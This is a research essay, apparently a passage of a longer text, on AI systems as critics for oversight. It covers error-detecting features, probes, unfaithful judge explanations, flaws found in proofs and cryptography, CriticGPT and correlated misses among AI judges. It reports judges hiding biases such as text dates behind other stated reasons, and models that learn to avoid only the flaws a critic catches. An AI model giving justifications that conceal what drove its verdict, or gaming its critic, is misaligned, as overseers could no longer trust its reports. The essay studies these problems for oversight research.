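Larger models can represent the concept that explains a case even when the text never names it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose what to ask about a patient. She was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances", which was a good choice because disturbed vision is a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

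The researchers looked for internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts and are unrelated to the surface features of a text. The patient's pregnancy and, to a lesser extent, her blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, which the prompt did not mention by name. Those features activated others for further signs of the disease. Features for gallbladder and bile duct problems, the main alternative, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the alternative.

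This looks much like a doctor's illness script. But it was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model sensibly asked about chest pain, but they could not tell from the trace whether it had weighed heart failure against a blocked artery. Neither case involved judging someone else's diagnosis.

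An earlier result is closer to criticism. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When the researchers artificially activated it on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they suppressed it on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

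The feature therefore influences what the model does and is more than a spelling detector. But a reader can spot most of these errors within a line or two, unlike a missing security check that matters only because of how the rest of the program behaves. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that naming a feature after the examples that activate it most gives false confidence about what it represents, since it may usually be active on other things.

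*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the best internal feature it found for incorrect code responded to irregularities such as the word "None", and even to words in foreign languages. The corresponding feature for correct code responded to formatting, so tidy but faulty programs activated it. The error feature had an F1 of 82%, which overstated how well it detected errors, as F1 also did in the paired tests on code. Its AUC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

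### Can a model's hidden states reveal an error?

Much of the work from 2026 uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested probes on models writing out solutions to mathematics problems. Their best-known result, an AUC of 0.95, comes from a 3-billion-parameter model. That model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right, so the probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than the model's own ratings did. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the AUC was 0.85.

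Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them. Their evidence is weaker than the AUC suggests, because a probe can do well just by recognising hard problems. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that only distinguished easy problems from hard ones would reach an AUC of 0.90 without detecting any errors.

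The fair comparison is between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe rated wrong attempts as more likely to be wrong by a moderate 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations for three of the four ordinary models, but by only 0.13 for the fourth. For the reasoning model, it rated right attempts as more likely to be wrong, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, which is too few to support a conclusion. The probe also had little practical use. Choosing the attempt it rated best out of 12 gave the 3-billion-parameter model 62% accuracy, while choosing the most common answer gave 75%.

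In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter model's first attempt at a programming task would work. The probe used the model's hidden state at the end of the task description, before the model had written any code. It reached an AUC of 0.88, or 0.84 after adjusting for the length of the description. Since there was no code yet to contain a flaw, the signal must reflect something about the task or the model's grasp of it.

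In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judge programs that the models had written themselves, answering yes or no without written reasoning. The verdicts were mediocre, with an average accuracy of 57% to 74% across correct and incorrect programs. On most of the tests, methods based on hidden states identified the trustworthy verdicts with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for the models' confidence.

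Again, most of the signal reflected how hard each problem was. When the researchers trained on one programming language and tested on another, the AUC for Qwen3-Coder was only about 0.62 when comparing verdicts on the same problem. When they moved from puzzle-like problems to practical programming tasks, the methods trained on that model's hidden states did no better than chance.

Campos and colleagues also located a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping this part between two programs produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. In those same layers, it carried almost no information about whether the verdict was right once the programming language changed. Finding what controls a verdict is therefore not evidence that the model understands the code.

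Ideally, a probe would be trained on pairs of programs that differ only in the flaw, as the original and repaired versions of the readmission study do. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs by making one small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. On one of the paper's two sets of tasks, the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters separated the working programs from the altered ones with high accuracy. But the signal did not carry over to choosing the correct program among a model's real attempts, perhaps because it captured what an artificial edit looks like.

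Reasoning models may have clearer internal signs of error than ordinary models. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares how hidden states change as models write their answers. Near the end, the hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts differed clearly in a reasoning model but only slightly in an ordinary one. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that hidden states fluctuate more from layer to layer in factually wrong steps than in correct ones, even among steps of similar length. Both results concern a model's own reasoning. A model reviewing someone else's long paper might show the same signs, but these experiments don't test that.

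### Whether the written reasons drove the verdict

Experiments suggest that AI judges can leave out an important influence when they explain their verdicts, so an overseer who reads a critic's reasons may not learn what produced its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly justify the choice. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap moved GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 percentage points towards the "newer" text, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in those tests. In a similar experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that the judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

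Mentioning an influence did not remove it. On the factual answers, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in about half of their justifications, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Both models are older and gave only short reasons, which leave less room to disclose an influence than a long critique would.

Whether a model mentions a cue is also an imperfect test of its honesty. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it, or repeat it while reasoning independently. The paper also claims in its title that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A critic told that a junior developer wrote some code might look harder, find a real bug and describe it accurately. Its explanation would omit why it looked harder but still give a sound reason for the verdict.

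A model's verdict can also depend on whether it gives its reasons first. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware designs, includes a circuit meant to output 1 when its two inputs match. The design inverted both inputs and then checked whether they differed, which gives the opposite result. Gemma-4-31B, which had to give its verdict first, declared the design correct with full confidence. It then worked through the possible inputs and correctly concluded that the circuit did the opposite of what was intended. That analysis can't have produced the verdict, because the model wrote it afterwards. When models had to reason first, all 12 tested stopped giving rejections that contradicted their own reasoning.

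Having the model reason before it gives a verdict removes the contradiction, but the model might still be justifying a verdict it would have given anyway. A tester can check by altering the reasons. Yuan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which cutting a model's reasoning short often left its answer unchanged. When a critic reviews the readmission study, a tester could stop it after it notes that the 400 patients included the test patients, change the note to say that they did not, and let it finish. If the critic still reports the leak without returning to the methods section, its verdict probably didn't depend on the note.

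## What AI critics have found in real use

In 2026, AI systems found flaws that specialists had missed in group theory, theoretical physics and cryptography. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that AI can find only surface faults. But besides reading and judging, the systems usually relied on a proof checker, a second calculation or a running program, and how much credit the model deserves varies from case to case.

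### A false claim in a 15,000-page proof

The best-documented case comes from the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification lists them all, and its proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

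In October 2026, Axiom Math finished translating this proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables or conditions that an author had forgotten to state. Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy, or about one every 440 pages. Systems from another company, Math, Inc., can also detect and correct minor errors in papers, according to Scientific American.

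The most serious flaw was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a theorem that helps to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the proof depends. The theorem is true even though this proof of it was flawed.

Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) gives more detail. In his 1986 proof, John Walter asserted that a certain operation never leads out of a particular family of groups. But applying the operation to PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, gives a group that the family explicitly excludes because 7 is a Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of two). The wording of the assertion does not reveal this exception. Naming the group for which the claim fails is much more specific than advising someone to check the exceptional cases, which would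 apply to almost any proof in group theory.

Lean deserves part of the credit. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out that human readers let an author skip steps that look obvious, while Lean requires every step. An agent that reached Walter's assertion therefore couldn't take it on trust, as generations of readers apparently had.

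However, a claim may still be true when Lean rejects an attempt to prove it. Only a counterexample could show that the claim was false, and Huxiu credits the agents with producing one. Lean would not accept a proof with the gap in it, and the agents worked out what was wrong. People did much of the repair. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, and mathematicians devised a new route based on a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then proved the new theorem this route required.

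A proof checker can find gaps without showing which ones matter. Earlier in 2026, Axiom's system flagged an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann had stated but never proved in a 1976 theorem. When Scott Kominers, who has taught the theorem at Harvard, called his colleagues about the assumption, they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew it, though the headline of QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) makes the gap sound disastrous. A proof checker would flag Aumann's assumption and Walter's false claim in the same way, because each lacks a proof, and it took a counterexample to show that Walter's was a real mistake.

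Proof checkers can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed by its developers, that let a very short, bogus proof of the theorem pass. For ordinary criticism, such bugs matter less than the lack of a formal version of most papers. A proof checker could not have detected the problem with the readmission study's choice of variables, for example.

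### When the answer key was wrong

A test of physics problems exposed experts' mistakes in a different way. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to verify and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, got 49 right.

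The model's score was lower at first. Chandra and colleagues then rechecked the problems it seemed to have got wrong, and they and the experts found subtle errors in several of the original solutions. After the experts corrected those solutions, the model's answer was right in each case. Physics tests may often have such errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports broken evaluations, after experts re-graded models' answers.

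In this test, GPT-6 Astra solved the problems itself rather than reviewing the experts' solutions. The grading compared the two answers, and people traced each disagreement to its source. The result still matters for criticism because a model grades an answer much more reliably when it can answer the question itself. But the test doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra could have found the faulty line in an expert's derivation.

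The model also raised false alarms. Without web search, it failed on three further problems and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible to solve, so anyone using it to screen the questions would have thrown out two good ones.

Another model made a mistake that resembles the Einstellung effect, as when a chess player goes wrong by continually returning to a familiar win. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used initial data from a relevant published paper instead of the data the problem specified. It didn't make this mistake when it had no web access, but Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once under each condition, so the difference may be chance.

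### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in how a programmer applied it, so they are flaws in deep structure. Determined critics had also missed them, since cryptographers come to trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which suggests that they trust the findings.

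It is unknown whether a model conceived an attack by itself or a researcher had the idea and used the model for the calculations. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timelines to keep attackers from using them. The announcement is therefore strong evidence that researchers working with AI can find deep flaws, but weak evidence about how the models reason.

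Anthropic was more open about two earlier results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but only in a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affects any system in use.

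Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why the HAWK attack is much easier to verify than the AES attack. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is a claimed improvement in speed, which is harder to check. A formal proof can help, but human experts often have to confirm that the theorem is worded correctly, because a computer will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

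Running the code can confirm an attack only after someone has thought of it. It also makes bad ideas easy to discard. If a model proposed 200 attacks on a scheme and one worked, a quick test would eliminate the other 199, and the public would hear only about the success. The combined system would look extremely precise, although the model's own precision would be 0.5%.

The same is true of software, where a tester can often confirm a bug by finding an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired one. But the models that AISLE tried on the FreeBSD bug usually flagged the repaired function as well. A model's opinion that code is vulnerable is much weaker evidence than a working attack, and one confirmed bug doesn't show what share of the model's other reports are correct.

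### Why successes give no miss rate

The counterexample to Walter's claim shows that AI systems can notice more than wording and layout, no matter how many other flaws they missed. But a single success provides almost no evidence of how often they succeed.

An announcement of the errors a model found isn't enough to calculate its recall, the share of all the errors present that it caught. Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 papers and announces that it found five deep errors. The model's recall was 100% if the papers contained only those five, but 1% if they contained 500. The company also decides which results to announce, and Axiom, Anthropic and OpenAI all benefit when their systems look capable.

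These successes also took unusual effort. Axiom ran dozens of agents on one theorem for 24 days, while mathematicians directed them and Lean rejected every incomplete argument. An author who asks a chatbot to review a draft gets none of this, so Axiom's results are a poor guide to what that author should expect.

Neither recall nor precision can be worked out for Axiom's project either, even though its agents went through the entire proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking, verified every logical step. This guarantees the new proof but not the list of errors in the old one, because an agent that meets a faulty argument can prove the result another way without noticing the fault. Axiom's count also leaves out any cases where an agent wrongly suspected a sound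 published argument.

Fewer accounts mention a flaw that the critic missed. In September 2026, a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a short paper about an error in one of theHigherGeometer's own papers. The sender, whom theHigherGeometer suspected of using AI, had found a false lemma and supplied a counterexample. But the section's main theorem didn't need the lemma, and the sender had missed a more basic error, an incorrect description of a key definition that all the later results relied on.

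As theHigherGeometer remarked, anyone who understood the basic material would ideally have noticed the problem with the definition first. But the journal's referee missed it too, so the oversight doesn't prove that an AI wrote the critique. If an AI did write it, the critique fits neither human pattern well. A novice would be unlikely to construct a counterexample in infinite-dimensional geometry, and an expert should have cared more about the definition. This is only an anecdote, and nobody has shown that the sender used AI. But it records both a flaw the critique found and one it missed in the same paper, which most announcements don't do.

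### AI reviews at conferences

Conference trials reduce the selection problem because the AI reviews every paper, not just those that make good stories. At AAAI-26, a system built on a leading model examined each paper in five stages. It could run Python code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports a cost of less than $1 a paper. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

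Authors and members of the programme committee, who review the papers and recommend decisions, could then fill in a questionnaire about individual reviews:

| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | Committee members | 46.6% | 21.3% |
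| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught | Committee members | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee members | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

The answers suggest that the AI reviewer had different strengths from the human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also considered AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points). Some complained in written comments that the system misread equations and tables or had trouble judging which problems were important. GPT-5 also had trouble ranking problems when it searched for planted errors.

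The low share of people who changed their evaluation is harder to interpret. At least 32% of committee members must have thought that the AI had found something a human would struggle to catch, but did not say that it changed their view of the paper. The concern may have been real but unimportant. The reviewer may already have planned to reject the paper, or may not have trusted the AI.

All of these figures measure respondents' opinions, not whether any particular comment was correct. A reviewer who skimmed the paper might give the AI credit for catching a flaw that wasn't there. Respondents also knew which review came from an AI. There were 22,977 papers, but only 2,009 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

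In 2025, the ICLR conference used a language model to criticise reviews rather than papers. It encouraged reviewers to refine their draft comments with the model's suggestions, which were meant to make the comments clearer and easier to act on, according to Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*.

Yun and colleagues propose a similar system. In one of their examples, a reviewer writes that the experiments on a dataset are insufficient. The system notes which dataset the paper used and asks the reviewer to name the additional test they want and explain why. A reviewer of the readmission study might respond by changing "more baselines are needed" to "compare the model with logistic regression". The new comment is better, and anyone counting accepted suggestions would record a success, but the review still wouldn't mention the leak.

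### Comments that programmers act on

Code review provides firmer evidence than a questionnaire because researchers can check whether a programmer changed the code after a comment. Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers made a change in response to about half of the comments from OpenAI's automated reviewer. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of their automated reviewer's findings as incorrect. Both companies were assessing their own tools.

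These numbers are good evidence that programmers find the comments useful, but neither measures precision. A programmer may ignore a correct warning because the code will soon be deleted, or accept a doubtful one because the change is quick and does no harm. Few people bother to mark a comment as wrong, so a finding that nobody marked may be correct, trivial or unread. The two companies' figures can't be combined, but they suggest how large a share of comments could be neither acted on nor marked incorrect.

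Acceptance rates measure depth even less well. Suppose one reviewer suggests 100 clearer variable names and another reports 100 bugs that arise only when two parts of a program interact. If programmers act on 50 comments from each, both reviewers have the same acceptance rate. In practice, the first may have a higher rate, because a programmer can judge a name at a glance but might need an hour to confirm an interaction bug. An acceptance rate can therefore favour surface criticism, as agreement with human reviewers does.

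A company could use its existing records to sort accepted comments by whether the resulting change affected what the program does, and then by whether the problem was visible in the lines under review or depended on code elsewhere. Bugs found later in code the AI had reviewed would show some of what it missed, although bugs that nobody finds would not be counted.

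## What this means for using AI critics in oversight

Capable AI systems produce more code, analysis and research than people can check, and much of it is hard for most people to judge. One plan is for AI critics to check the work and for people to check the critics. This relies on a complaint being easier to confirm than to come up with. A statistician with 200 papers to review might overlook the leak in the readmission study, but she can confirm it in a minute once a critic points to the sentence about "all 400 patients".

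That works only for the flaws a critic reports. When a critic reports nothing, people can't tell whether the work is sound or the critic missed something. The plan therefore depends on which flaws critics miss, and on whether anyone else would catch them.

### An early trial with CriticGPT

Developers often train chatbots by having people rate answers and then adjusting the model to produce more of what the raters like. In the 2024 paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI warned that this method breaks down once even experts can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in ChatGPT's code so that raters could judge it better. To create training material, paid contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and tried to choose ones that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

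CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think better human reviewers could surely beat the tested models.

The trial also gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft, which they could edit, cut or extend. They often deleted comments and less often added any. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and they raised fewer false alarms and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. But their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors probably didn't catch most of the bugs it missed.

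OpenAI also ran the critic on training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem and contractors rechecked the answer using its critique, they found a substantial fault 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The difference may partly reflect the critic's selection of worse answers, which is itself useful.

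McAleese and colleagues used short code samples and did not test whether better ratings produce a better model. They caution that critics could remove some human biases from the ratings while adding consistent biases of their own.

### What an average hides

Suppose a batch of reports contains 100 flaws. Fifty are visible on the surface, and a critic finds 90% of them. The other 50 are deep, and it finds 30% of those, so its overall recall is 60%. The team fixes everything the critic reports, then gives the reports to a second critic with the same recall on each type of flaw. Within each type, the second critic's misses are independent of the first's.

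| | Surface flaws | Deep flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by the first critic | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Left after repairs | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Found by the second critic | 4.5 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Left after both | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |

Each critic misses 40 of 100 flaws on average, and two together miss 25. Calculating from the average alone would give 16 (40% of 40). The second critic is as good as the first but finds only 15 of the remaining 40 flaws, or 37.5%, because the first has already found most of the easy ones. A third would find about 31% of what was left, leaving 17 flaws, compared with 6 if calculated from the average. It would take seven critics to find 90% of the deep flaws.

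A critic's recall on fresh work overstates the share of flaws it will find in work that a similar critic has already checked. Training can have the same effect. If a developer rewards a model for work that a critic approves, the model will tend to stop making the flaws the critic catches and keep making those it misses. The critic will then report fewer flaws, which looks like progress even if the deep flaws all remain.

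The overlap between two critics can be just as misleading. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A team could estimate the number of flaws in the same way by giving both critics the original reports. Each critic finds 60 flaws, and 45 of these are found by both (40.5 surface and 4.5 deep), so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together the critics have found 75 different flaws, so the team would conclude that only 5 remain, when there are 25. Doing the calculation separately for each type gives the correct totals of 50 surface flaws and 50 deep ones.

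The best system that Nguyen and colleagues tested was much better at finding flawed experiments than small edits to formulas, so real critics aren't always better at finding surface flaws than deeper ones. The arithmetic holds whenever recall differs between types of flaw, but a team has to measure which types its critic misses most often.

### Evidence that critics share misses

In the example, two critics miss many of the same flaws only because deep flaws are hard for both. Critics could also miss the same flaws because similar training data left them with the same gaps. The two causes look alike when there is only one critic, but they call for different remedies. A checker with different knowledge could catch flaws missed because of gaps in training, while flaws that are hard for everyone may need more time or a better method.

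Tests with planted errors provide the most direct evidence on whether AI critics miss the same flaws. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same reviewing program, and each found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. Together they found 83.3%, but they would have found 99.3% if their misses had been independent. However, 17.5% of the planted errors that the researchers checked by hand were doubtful or not errors at all. That is close to the 16.7% that all six models missed, so some of the shared misses may not have been real errors.

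Litvak's results also suggest that different systems tend to miss the same errors. The best system from each of five suppliers found 71, 60, 57, 42 and 30 of his 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, these five together would have missed about 2 errors, but all his systems together missed 7. Pooling still helped a great deal, since the best system alone missed 29. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so repetition was no substitute for a different critic.

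Broader studies have used tasks other than criticism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for company and design.

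Models with different brand names may also be the same underlying model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. A simple version is

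k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a refined version that also considers which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. By that measure, mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable.

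They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice questions with a known answer, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. This is probably because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues observed the same effect, and also found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves. Both biases make it harder for a model to oversee a more capable one.

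### How much a panel of judges is worth

Newer models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They expressed the value of a panel as a number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten small open judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err on 8% of items, independence predicts that both will err on 0.6%. At 7.7 times that rate, it is about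 5%, so when one is wrong, the other usually is too.

Mistakes in the labels could account for much of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong and both judges got those items right, the judges would appear to err together on 4.2% of items, or 6.5 times the expected rate, even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference to the correlation among the small judges, but accurate judges make fewer real errors, so wrong labels would account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

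Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Their errors were much less correlated with those of small open models, at only 0.07. Adding five small open models to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent errors help only if the added judges are also good enough. On the same dataset, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

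A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. The Decider is a retrained version of a Qwen language model, so it may differ less from ordinary language models than it appears to. Some of the agreement may also have arisen because human raters used the scale in ways that the instructions didn't mention.

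*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the nearest test of whether a second company's critic helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A second review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, was no improvement on a second review by Claude. The evidence is thin because Song had to discard one set of baseline results and could not fully verify the others.

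These studies make it very likely that critics miss the same flaws more often than chance would produce. They don't establish how much of this overlap comes from common training. Most of them use multiple-choice questions or ratings, where a model has to answer, whereas a critic that misses a flaw doesn't mention it.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Some oversight requires judging a piece of work as a whole. If AI systems take over part of AI safety research, someone has to decide which of their proposals deserve time and money. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one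 researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The weakest model scored about 41%, and nearly all the models were within about 10 points of 50%, the range that guessing would produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

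The human figure of 77% describes how well people do on pairs with a clear winner. Before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The 77% is also an estimate that Baig and colleagues made by combining scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

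One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes on each group of 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models typically wrote no more than a few thousand tokens per comparison, without discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but the other models did not improve consistently with more thinking. A fairer test would give both the researchers and the models a day and access to the literature, and the result might be quite different.

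Two partial causes of failure emerged in the test, and both look like reactions to surface features. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, the model got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, much worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

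Beyond these two biases, the test doesn't show why models fail. They may lack judgment, or their criteria may differ from those of these ten researchers. Nobody has carried out the proposed projects to see which would succeed, so a model that agrees with the researchers isn't necessarily right.

### When people trust the wrong advice

The plan assumes that people can tell a critic's good reports from its bad ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with CORA, an AI adviser that answers medical questions and cites sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer to each question, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

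The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They always answered alone first, so some of the gain could come from a second look, but the net improvement of 87 answers out of 736 is large.

The harm was concentrated where the advice looked well supported:

| Situation | Physician judged that a source supported CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
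|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

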